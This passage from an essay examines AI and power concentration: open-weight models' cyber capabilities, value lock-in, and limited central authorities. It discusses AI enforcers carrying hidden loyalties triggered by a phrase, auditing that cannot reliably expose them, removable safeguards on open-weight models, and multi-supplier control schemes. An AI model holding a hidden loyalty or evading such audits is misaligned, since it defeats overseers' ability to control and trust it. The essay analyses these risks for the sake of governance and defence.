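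One reader objected that this is a bet that defenders will have the advantage against every threat a small group ever becomes able to pose. cousin_it accepts that an exception is possible, but considers the danger from unchecked rulers much more certain. Some of his examples also rely on a police force or state having stronger AI than the attacker. Herd points out that whoever has the strongest AI could use it to attack as well as to defend.

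In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes making defence easier through "defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster. Cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software would protect people without giving anyone much power over them. Bostrom supports a similar policy, combined with slowing dangerous technologies. He warns that it can't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence once the technologies for both are fully developed.

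States have also relied on deterrence. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, notably from submarines, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to find, in which fear of the other side's first strike could have started a war even though only two governments could have fought it. So reducing the number of powerholders from thousands to two might make the world less safe if each of the two had more reason to attack.

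Deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die or who expect to stay anonymous. Herd thinks deterrence might keep the peace between states for a while, but not indefinitely, because accidents and betrayals would eventually happen. If the risk of war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war within a century would be 63 percent.

### Sharing decisions without sharing weapons

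People can share decisions about AI, and the wealth it creates, without each having the power to cause a catastrophe. A French voter helps choose a government that has nuclear weapons, but can't launch one. Similarly, billions of people could vote on the rules for AI, own what it produces and use it every day, without any one of them controlling an unrestricted system. In the model with promoters and rivals, the destroyer rate would then matter only among people who could get around the restrictions.

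Another reader of the debate pointed out that AI companies already do something like this, giving most people who can pay access to their strongest models but restricting what the models will help with. The reader would like the restrictions to be more democratic and the system to be better protected against anyone seizing it, including the company itself or a head of state. Bostrom similarly suggests having a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine.

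Customers of such a service still depend on whoever can switch it off. The Next Web reports that a US export-control order in June 2026 restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce this rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the capability that worried the government. The order therefore took the two models away from law-abiding customers without removing the danger.

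People might also use their wealth to regain the power to destroy. Someone rich enough to own a private data centre and laboratory could build what the public service refused to provide. Inspectors might also be unable to reach an owner in another galaxy. A useful test of an arrangement is what its richest or most remote member could do without anyone else's consent. If that comes to include making weapons, the arrangement has started to spread destructive power along with wealth.

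### Open-weight models in 2026

Restricting access works only if nobody gives away an equally capable system. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can remove these models' safeguards and that developers can neither monitor private copies nor recall them.

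AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier, at roughly half the cost. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

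*Open-weight models* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different measures, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI's tests. For general capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

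Open models could still fall further behind closed ones. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it doesn't claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found the open-weight model Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading US models, and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attacks.

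On 24 July 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter supporting open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI soon joined them, though both sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers can't control weights after release. It argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It also compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. But a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in published weights can't correct the copies that attackers have already downloaded.

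Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that AI might help someone create a pandemic quickly, while defending against it could take years. Both sides have commercial interests, since many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that open models make more useful, and Anthropic sells closed models. Neither the letter nor the reply includes a measurement of whether attackers or defenders gain more.

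### Attack and defence in software

AISI's tests also don't measure how often AI attacks would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests do show that AI is getting better at attacking.

In theory, better AI could help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) describe in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* Suppose a program has 20 security flaws, and attackers and defenders have the same chance of finding each one, independently. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers get in if they find at least one that defenders missed.

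| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

A head start for defenders could make the middle of this transition much safer. If defenders can find 99 percent of the flaws while attackers can find only half, the attackers' chance of getting in is about 10 percent. But defenders also have to fix the flaws in time. If both sides can find 99.9 percent of them but defenders fix only 90 percent of those they find before an attack, the attackers' chance of getting in is 88 percent.

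The lag of open-weight models therefore matters mainly relative to how long defence takes. Six months may be enough for a large company that installs updates quickly to repair its software, but not for a hospital with old equipment. Six months would be far too short if protecting people against a new disease took several years.

### What would count as evidence

Herd's case for restricting access would be stronger if attackers with six-month-old open models regularly defeated defenders with the newest closed ones, or if there were a field in which attacks came to need few resources while defence remained slow despite heavy investment. Wide access would look safer if losses from cyberattacks stayed flat or fell after open models matched the capabilities that had alarmed governments in closed ones. In biology, the most reassuring evidence would be that health services could detect a new disease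 and protect most people within weeks.

A long period without a catastrophe would tell us less than failed attacks would, because even a 5 percent annual risk would leave about a 60 percent chance of a decade without one. Failed attacks would be especially informative if investigators published how far the attackers got and what stopped them. If secure software and clean air were usually enough to stop attacks, wide access could continue without much surveillance. If the police stopped attacks only by watching more and more of everyone's private life, Herd's warning that surveillance would concentrate power would be coming true.

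## How mistakes get corrected or become permanent

Whoever controls AI will make some mistakes about what is valuable, so the long-run result depends partly on whether anyone can undo them. In the past, nobody could make a mistake last forever. Rulers died, their heirs wanted different things, and rivals or bad harvests brought down what they had built. Advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change, and bad values would then persist as easily as good ones.

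### How AI could make values last

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if many long-run outcomes were likely before then and far fewer are likely afterwards. The definition includes laws that a dictator could change but almost certainly never will. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) treats lock-in as a strong form of path dependence. Path dependence means that the long-run outcome depends on events that could easily have gone another way.

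Suppose a dominant government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and enforce it, then gives the AGI command of the police and army. It stores copies in many places so no single accident can destroy them all. The working versions will change as they learn, so the government regularly reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

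Copying can make the stored values extremely durable. Suppose there are 11 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and every year the majority version replaces any others. An error can become the majority version only if at least six copies fail in the same year. If the copies fail independently, that would happen about once in two quadrillion years.

Such a regime would also avoid succession crises. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to train close imitations of himself in the 1950s, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with them. A future dictator might not need secret police, because he could design subjects who sincerely supported him. Free people could also make their values permanent. A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith, and parents might choose their children's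 moral views. If moral progress depends partly on new generations seeing things differently, such choices could stop it even without a dictator.

A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Its leaders might secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If their chance of losing power is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later period, they have an 81 percent chance of keeping power forever. If the chance of losing power stays at 10 percent per period, they will eventually lose it.

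### Whether such stability is realistic

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still decays as people keep changing it. Written constitutions have a poor record too. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of them last less than about 19 years.

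These examples are weaker evidence about AI enforcers, since no nation had a perfect copy of its founders to be compared with. But even an exact copy may not settle new cases. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in the new situations that advanced AI creates. For example, an enforcer might have to decide whether a merged pair of digital minds gets one vote or two, and its founders' values might not provide an answer. Its rulings could then drift even if its stored values stayed the same. That would make the future less predictable without making mistakes easier to correct, because citizens still couldn't overrule the enforcer.

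The enforcer would also have to be replaced or improved as technology advanced. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an AI that helps build a successor only if the successor has the same guarantees, and notes that steering behaviour across many generations would presumably be harder than doing so once. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing on a guarantee, the guarantee would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations.

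Finnveden and his colleagues say an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, thinks such an agreement would require something close to world peace. He adds that technology needn't make values uniform, since writing let people preserve many more ideas. His objection is strong against a lock-in that everyone negotiates, but weaker against a single country that wins the AI race and needs nobody's agreement, or against many countries that each make their own values permanent at home.

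Karnofsky writes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that outside attack is the cause of change that technology seems least likely to remove. But the threat of attack could also end if one power got far ahead, if rival powers divided the galaxy between them, or if space settlements proved much easier to defend than to attack. Values might also settle without anyone planning it. A reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, points out that social change follows technological, economic and demographic change, all of which should slow after a burst of rapid growth.

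MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Most of the variance would remain, so even on his view the risk of permanent mistakes is serious, but they are not certain.

### Correction in time

An arrangement of control has to make society likely to correct its mistakes before they become permanent. A simple model shows how to calculate that likelihood. Suppose society has adopted a bad policy, such as treating digital minds as property. Each year there is a chance *c* that it corrects the policy and a chance *k* that it makes the policy permanent. If these rates are small and constant, the chance that correction comes first is *c*/(*c* + *k*), the same formula as for the ruler who might close his mind before he asked for a challenge. If *c* is 1 percent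 and *k* is 2 percent, this chance is one third.

| Change to the arrangement | *c* | *k* | Chance of correction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| People find and fix errors faster | 4% | 2% | 67% |
| Policies are harder to make permanent | 1% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Both | 4% | 0.5% | 89% |
| Only the technology for lock-in advances faster | 1% | 20% | 5% |

An arrangement can raise *c* by trying policies on a small scale first, publishing the results, and paying advocates to speak for those who can't complain. It can lower *k* by granting leases instead of permanent titles, or by forbidding anyone to train AI enforcers that nobody can retrain. One test is to look at the last few important decisions it reversed and how long each reversal took. If reversals need permission from more and more people, or if officials describe a policy as irreversible before anyone has reviewed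 it, the chance of correction is probably falling.

Halving the rates of both lock-in and correction doesn't change the result, which depends on whether lock-in speeds up more than correction does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical century of events compressed into ten years, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. AI advisers could help people think faster, but elections, court cases and changes of heart may not speed up nearly as much as technology.

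### Correction by one ruler or by many people

A single ruler can correct a mistake faster than anyone else. China kept its zero-COVID policy for nearly three years, then abandoned most of it in December 2022, within two weeks of protests spreading across several cities. No province could veto the change, but neither could any province have tried a different policy earlier and shown the others the results. The sudden reversal also exposed the whole country to infection at about the same time.

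Under a secure ruler, *c* is the chance that one person changes his mind, which depends on how open he is to argument. He can also make a policy permanent with a single order, so *k* may be high.

The ruler's errors also apply everywhere. With the rates in the first row of the table, he has a one-third chance of correcting the policy for the whole world and a two-thirds chance of never correcting it. If a thousand independent powerholders face the same rates, almost certainly about a third of them will correct it. The expected amount of correction is the same in both cases, but with many powerholders, other places could learn from those that correct the policy.

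Imitation could greatly increase the share of the world that eventually corrects the error. Suppose each powerholder's annual chance of correcting it rises by 1 percentage point for every tenth of the world that has already done so. That share then rises from 33 to about 61 percent. This assumes that powerholders can see the results and care about them. If the bad policy is more profitable, they might copy it instead.

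People can also leave a place that mistreats them, which makes the mistreatment visible and reduces what others gain from it. But in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman warns that leaving can weaken the pressure for reform. Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers switched to trucks instead of complaining. Some beings also can't leave, such as farm animals and digital minds that run on their owners' computers. If they can't vote either, a majority that profits from mistreating them could keep winning fair elections and continue to do so.

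### Vetoes and vested claims

Spreading power more widely often gives more people a veto. Suppose a federation of thirty governments has adopted a bad rule, and each government independently has a 90 percent chance of supporting its repeal. Repeal is almost certain to pass if it needs a simple majority, but has only a 4 percent chance if it needs unanimity.

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. By the eighteenth century this veto had paralysed the parliament, and neighbouring powers bribed members to keep it that way. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the state no longer existed.

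Vetoes can also prevent lock-in, because it is hard to get unanimous agreement to make a bad rule permanent. It is therefore best to make permanent commitments hard to adopt and ordinary rules easy to repeal. Many arrangements instead let a bare majority create a right, such as ownership of digital workers, but require the owners' consent to end it. The owners will have paid for the workers, borrowed against them and planned their lives around them, so they will demand compensation or refuse to sell. These rights are easiest to limit before anyone buys the workers.

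### How distributed control can lock in

A democracy can vote to make a wrong permanent. In early 1861, both houses of the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. With an AI to enforce it, such a clause might have remained binding even after everyone who voted for it had changed their minds. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* cites a binding vote by all of humanity on every aspect of the future as an example of a plan that wouldn't work, so having many voters does not by itself protect against permanent mistakes.

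The first division of space could be just as permanent, because if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them. It could also come early, since Forethought estimates that sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. A "finders keepers" rule would give nearly everything to the powers that happened to lead at the time. An auction would favour whoever was richest. Even a carefully chosen principle could be wrong, and later trade would start from the division it produced.

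Thousands of owners could therefore produce a future that nobody could correct, without any dictator planning it. The early steps might come soon. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether this lead could lock rivals out of space.

Treaties could become permanent as well. After inspecting each other's systems, two countries might agree to have all their military AI enforce the same treaty. This could prevent war between them for as long as both countries survived. It could also preserve a border, or a promise never to discuss some subject, long after both peoples regretted it.

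### Delay and expiry dates

Delaying permanent decisions gives people time to discover mistakes first. In the model, a 30-year ban on such decisions sets *k* to zero for that period. With *c* still at 1 percent a year, the chance of correcting a mistake before it becomes permanent rises from 33 to 51 percent.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more general reason to wait. As *Metis AI* (2026) explains, they showed in 1974 that staying able to act on new information has a "quasi-option value" when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Suppose a plan for dividing space has a 60 percent chance of being right, and is worth 100 if right and 20 if wrong. Its average value is 68. If people could wait and learn for certain which plan was right, they would get 100 minus the value lost to the delay. If that loss is 5, waiting is worthwhile when it has at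 least a 16 percent chance of revealing the answer.

Ord estimates that waiting a century would cut us off from only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe. The larger losses are likely to be on Earth, where people might die because a general slowdown had delayed technologies that would have saved them. A ban also needs enforcement, which may require a powerful central body.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests easier forms of delay, such as a clause in new space laws that would require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Another rule could take effect only when the space economy reached 1 percent of Earth's. Slowing AI would be harder, because each country would be tempted to race ahead in secret. But leaders who already hold power have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months, and countries that can detect each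 other's cheating could reward restraint year after year. One version of the plan gives a single country a long lead so that it can slow down without falling behind, which could produce the concentrated power that delay was supposed to prevent.

Expiry dates let people make rules now without binding later generations. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill would give major new institutions expiry dates too, perhaps measured in computation instead of years, since digital minds could live through centuries of debate in one calendar year.

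Legislators can remove an expiry date as easily as they added it. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date can also be risky if nobody agrees on a renewal. The end of a ban on claiming galaxies could start a scramble that no later vote can undo, so the safer default is for the ban to continue until people agree on a replacement.

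### What to keep secure

Refusing all lock-in would leave even good settlements, such as a ban on slavery, open to repeal by every generation. Openness may not last either. Karnofsky points out that a society that rejects lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, and a few years under a government that favours lock-in could be enough to impose it permanently. Even a very small annual chance of this would add up over thousands of years.

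Whether to make a decision permanent depends on how likely it is to be right and how well people would do if they left the question open. Suppose a society that gets a question wrong has a 2 percent chance each year of correcting itself, and one that gets it right has a 1 percent chance of going wrong. In the long run, it will be right about two thirds of the time. A permanent ban on slavery therefore does better than leaving the question open if people are 95 percent sure that slavery is wrong and their confidence is justified. But if they are only 50 percent sure how to divide the galaxies, they should leave that question open. Zealots are also 95 percent sure of their views, so people can't use confidence alone to decide what to make permanent.

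MacAskill thinks people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) similarly proposes that AI should protect a minimum level of welfare and the people and institutions needed for moral thought to continue, rather than a final morality. Free speech, the right to leave and the power to repeal laws would be natural candidates for protection, because people with almost any values would need them to discover and undo their mistakes.

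Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect reflection and restrain competition could cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. His objection is most serious if the central power also decides which opinions count as a threat to reflection. It would be less serious if that power were limited to keeping people free to leave and stopping anyone from abolishing elections, and if the people it protected could replace it.

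## Designs that join a limited central authority to widely spread control

Several thinkers have designed a central authority that would keep the peace, protect people's freedom to leave, and let communities decide almost everything else. The best-known design is in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. People start or join communities with whatever rules they like, and a minimal state stops the communities from attacking one another. One of his reasons, quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), is that even if a single pattern of society were ideal, people would be very unlikely to succeed in planning it. They have to try different ways of living instead, and Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* argues that competition for members would speed up the search.

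Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines a similar world of small nations, where people pick the one whose beliefs suit them. A global body called UniGov can override any nation, but unifixion explains in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* that it has a very narrow mandate to make sure every society lets people leave. Bostrom's singleton could also enforce only a few rules. Unlike Nozick's state, it would by definition be secure against every challenger, so a mistake in those rules could last.

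The political economist Elinor Ostrom questioned whether one central authority has to do everything. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described villagers who had managed forests, pastures and irrigation canals for generations under their own rules, sometimes within larger bodies that handled larger problems. When she and her colleagues compared American police departments, they found no large central department that outperformed small ones in similar neighbourhoods, though some services, such as crime laboratories, worked better on a larger scale. Her approach to AI control would give several overlapping authorities power over the same community, so that one could act when another failed.

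The last design, which Forethought favours for funding moral public goods, combines widely spread power with a government that can tax. It rules out both total individual control of resources and millions of independent polities that nobody can compel to contribute.

An imaginary community called Calder would test all five designs. It has 50,000 citizens and a million digital workers, who run on its own computers. Some of the workers suffer whenever they miss a quota. None can leave, because the founders control the computers, and the founders designed most of the workers not to want to leave. Calder attacks nobody, pays its taxes and lets its human citizens leave whenever they like.

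### What the centre forbids

All of these designs forbid aggression between communities. Whether Calder breaks that rule depends on whether its workers have rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that a society may use force only to uphold an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights not to be interfered with. If the workers have such rights, confining them is aggression and even a minimal centre may step in. Otherwise, it must leave Calder alone. So the centre must decide who has rights even if it enforces only this rule.

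A ban on weapons that could kill millions has the strongest case, since a single violation could do irreversible harm. But inspectors who search data centres for weapons research would also see Calder's workers, and the central authority would have to decide whether to let the inspectors report what they saw. Allowing such reports would turn a weapons agreement into a way to police how communities treat their members, while forbidding them would require the authority to ignore suffering it knows about.

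The centre also needs a rule about unclaimed resources, because a community can dominate the others without attacking anyone. Forethought notes that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim that energy and outgrow everyone else. Calder, for example, could run a trillion workers if it were free to claim enough sunlight to grow a millionfold. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it.

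The most contested choice is whether to ban cruelty inside communities. The case for a ban is that it could protect a very large number of beings. Even if there is only a 20 percent chance that Calder's workers can suffer, the expected number who can is 200,000, four times the number of citizens. The case against is that the centre would have to define suffering for unfamiliar minds, and could use its definition against monasteries that fast or schools that are strict. A narrower rule would forbid creating a mind that may be able to suffer but can't contact an outside advocate. This would leave most of the judgement to the minds themselves, but since people can design minds never to complain, someone would still have to inspect the designs.

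| Design | Could it stop Calder? |
|---|---|
| Nozick's minimal state | Only if the workers count as people with rights |
| Alexander's UniGov | Yes, if the right to leave covers digital minds |
| Singleton with a few rules | Only if one of the rules covers the workers, and an omission could be permanent |
| Ostrom's overlapping authorities | Yes, if any authority with power over Calder objects |
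| Forethought's taxing government | Yes, if enough voters care about the workers |

Calder's founders could also ask what right any centre has to rule people who never agreed to it. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that Nozick's justification of even a minimal state fails at every step. Someone who judges legitimacy by results, as Arneson does, could reply that protecting a million workers is enough to justify the centre. But people who want any centre to do more could give the same reply, so it can't by itself keep the centre small.

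### What the centre funds

Even a centre that only enforces bans has to pay for courts and inspectors. Protecting Calder's workers would also require advocates, and computers to run those who left. If computing for one worker costs $500 a year, a $10,000 fund invested at 5 percent would pay for it indefinitely, so refuge for all million workers would cost $10 billion.

If taxpayers covered this, other communities could create minds, profit from them and leave the public to support them. Paying Calder to stop would be worse, because others could then create suffering minds to be paid to stop. The centre could instead require anyone who creates a mind to deposit the $10,000 first. The deposit would make confined workers less profitable. It would also burden poor communities that meant to treat digital minds well, so the centre might lend those communities the money.

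Paying AI systems wages would reduce the need for a refuge fund. Forethought considers giving AI systems rights to decent treatment and to own themselves, so that people would have to pay them for their work. It thinks this would probably need international agreement, since those who followed the rules would otherwise be at a disadvantage, and it expects compliance to be very hard to verify.

### Who commands the enforcers

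In September 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. Later that month, President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in paratroopers, and the students went to class. The guardsmen excluded or protected the students depending on whose orders they followed. Designers of AI enforcers have to decide in advance whose orders take precedence.

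One option is to require several people to approve each use of force. Suppose nine keyholders answer to different institutions. Each has a 10 percent chance of working for a plotter, and each honest keyholder has a 10 percent chance of refusing a justified order. The table shows these two dangers separately, on the assumption that the keyholders fail independently.

| Approvals needed | Chance that plotters can act alone | Chance that a justified order fails |
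|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | Almost 0 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | Almost 0 | 61% |

A simple majority protects well against both dangers, but only if the enforcers obey the keyholders. If one company built all the enforcers, and there is a 2 percent chance that it gave them a hidden loyalty, that risk is more than twenty times the risk from corrupt keyholders. Forethought therefore suggests buying military AI from several suppliers. With three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one has built in a hidden loyalty rises to about 6 percent, but the chance that two or more have is only 0.12 percent. Splitting the contract helps if the other systems can overpower a disloyal third of the force, but it could make things worse if a third is enough to destroy a capital city.

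Forethought also proposes oversight by several branches of government, and AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups. It is hard to decide how much judgement the enforcers should have. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that wholly obedient AI is like a hammer, which can drive in a nail or hit a person equally easily. But if an AI is meant to have no aims of its own, any sign of an agenda would be a clear warning that something had gone wrong. If developers instead train it to value good outcomes, they may struggle to tell whether it is refusing on principle or from a hidden motive.

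But training for total obedience might also go wrong. MacAskill points out that models learn from human writing, where the people who obey any order tend to be psychopaths. He thinks which kind of AI is safer is an empirical question. He leans towards giving AI some broad, uncontroversial aims, such as keeping power widely distributed, without committing it to a particular moral theory.

Even obedient enforcers with a valid warrant could fail in Calder, because the founders might threaten to delete the workers if anyone approached. A rescue would have to take control of Calder's computers before the founders knew about it. A central authority able to do that could also take over any other community's computers. The keyholders could limit this danger by approving one named site at a time and publishing each warrant after the operation.

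### Leaving and joining

Nozick's case for exit rights starts from a thought experiment. Anyone can imagine a world into existence, and its inhabitants can do the same and move to the worlds they imagine. A world lasts only if nobody in it can think of a better one whose inhabitants would also choose to stay. If someone imagines a world full of servants, the servants will leave. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) explains that the model assumes people can leave a world or found a new one without expense, effort or loss.

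Real communities can exploit their members as long as leaving would hurt those members more. If a member would lose property, work and friendships worth $50,000 to her, the community can make her life that much worse before she leaves. It can also make leaving harder without physically confining anyone. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) quotes an account of Romani communities whose purity rules treat all outsiders as polluted. Members who believe this have nowhere tolerable to go, so the community's courts can enforce their rulings just by threatening to exclude people.

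A right to leave also does little for people if nobody has to let them in. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian, France, to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany. Germany still let Jews emigrate then if they gave up most of their property, but almost none of the countries agreed to take many more. Nozick's communities may choose their members, so the centre would have to run a place for people no community accepts, or pay some communities to take anyone.

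Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* discusses the difficulty that children never chose the community they grow up in. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the courts should first ask the children, who might want a life that needed more schooling. A central authority could require communities to teach children how other communities live and to let them visit. Some communities would see even this as an attack on their way of life.

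Digital workers are harder to protect than children. Moving one only requires copying some files, but the founders can refuse permission. The larger problem is that Calder's contented workers would pass Nozick's test, because their makers designed them to be unable to imagine a world they would rather live in. Exit rights protect only those who can want something else, so the centre would also need a rule about design, for instance that anyone who creates a mind must leave it able to understand the alternatives and to prefer them.

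Digital minds also complicate the right to join. A community of 10,000 might admit one digital mind that makes 20,000 copies of itself within a month, which would give the copies two thirds of the votes. The community could admit digital minds on the condition that copies share one vote, but this would become less fair if the copies lived apart for a century and no longer agreed on everything.

### How the rules change

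Copying digital minds could also give one community too much power over the central rules. If every mind in the world had a vote, Calder's founders could add a million loyal voters whenever they wanted to weaken a ban. Denying digital minds the vote would prevent this, but it would exclude those with the most at stake. Switzerland changes its constitution only when a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree. Under a similar rule, Calder might swing the popular vote, but it would still need a majority of communities to agree.

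The centre's powers should generally be harder to widen than to narrow, so that it stays limited. A new power might need the consent of three quarters of the communities and lapse after twenty years, while a simple majority could end an existing one. Protections for minds without a vote should be an exception, as Calder shows, because communities that profited from digital labour could otherwise repeal them by a simple majority. Forethought says we aren't yet wise enough to bind later generations on the rights of AI systems, so the details of these protections could expire on set dates while the basic protection stayed in force.

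### How failure would show

A central authority can expand its powers without any change to its founding text. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, grew more wheat than his federal quota allowed and used much of it on his own farm. In 1942, the Supreme Court upheld his penalty, because many farmers doing the same would together affect the national price. A rule against harming other communities could be read more and more broadly in the same way, since nearly everything a community does has some effect on others.

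A limited central authority may grow even if nobody seeks more power. Grimmelmann (2025), in *Cyber-Libertarian Exit*, observes that all online communities above a moderate size tend to develop a bureaucracy for moderating what members post. If the central authority's budget began at 5 percent of the economy and grew 2 percent a year faster than the economy, it would reach 36 percent within a century. An early sign of trouble would be a growing share of the authority's cases relying on its vaguest rule.

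Outsiders can't easily tell whether the enforcers have been captured, because captured enforcers will keep obeying lawful orders until the coup. Auditors could secretly test them with realistic unlawful orders and publish how often they refused. These tests wouldn't reliably expose a hidden loyalty activated by a particular phrase. Still, it would be a clear warning if a government cancelled the tests or moved all its contracts to one supplier.

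A low departure rate can mean that people are happy or that their right to leave exists only on paper. Inspectors can learn more by comparing how many people ask to leave with how many succeed, and by checking how those who left are living a year later. For Calder, inspectors could move a random sample of workers to neutral computers for a month and then ask whether they wanted to return. If many refused, intimidation had probably kept them quiet. If all of them wanted to go back, the test would reveal little, because the founders may have designed them to want that.

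Rules that look neutral can still impose one view of life. A right to leave assumes that the individual decides, which a community of partly merged minds might reject. A definition of cruelty based on pain would not cover a community that kept its workers blissful and ignorant. Recording which communities lose in the central courts could help detect such a bias. If the same few traditions keep losing under rules that mention none of them, the rules probably reflect a moral theory that those traditions don't share.

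### Rules that developers give their AI

Some parts of these designs exist in early forms, including rules against helping people seize power. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution requires Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and generally to put this above its other values. Anthropic says this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

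*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, quotes the most relevant passage of Claude's constitution, in which Claude is to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, legitimacy depends partly on whether people gain power through a fair process, remain accountable for it and act openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do.

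An AI with this rule is no longer purely intent-aligned, since it will sometimes refuse what the people directing it intend. The arrangement is a small version of a limited central authority, in which users decide almost everything and a few rules bind them all. The rule doesn't clearly cover Calder, because the founders aren't overthrowing anyone. Claude would have to decide whether absolute control over beings with no recognised rights counts as illegitimate power.

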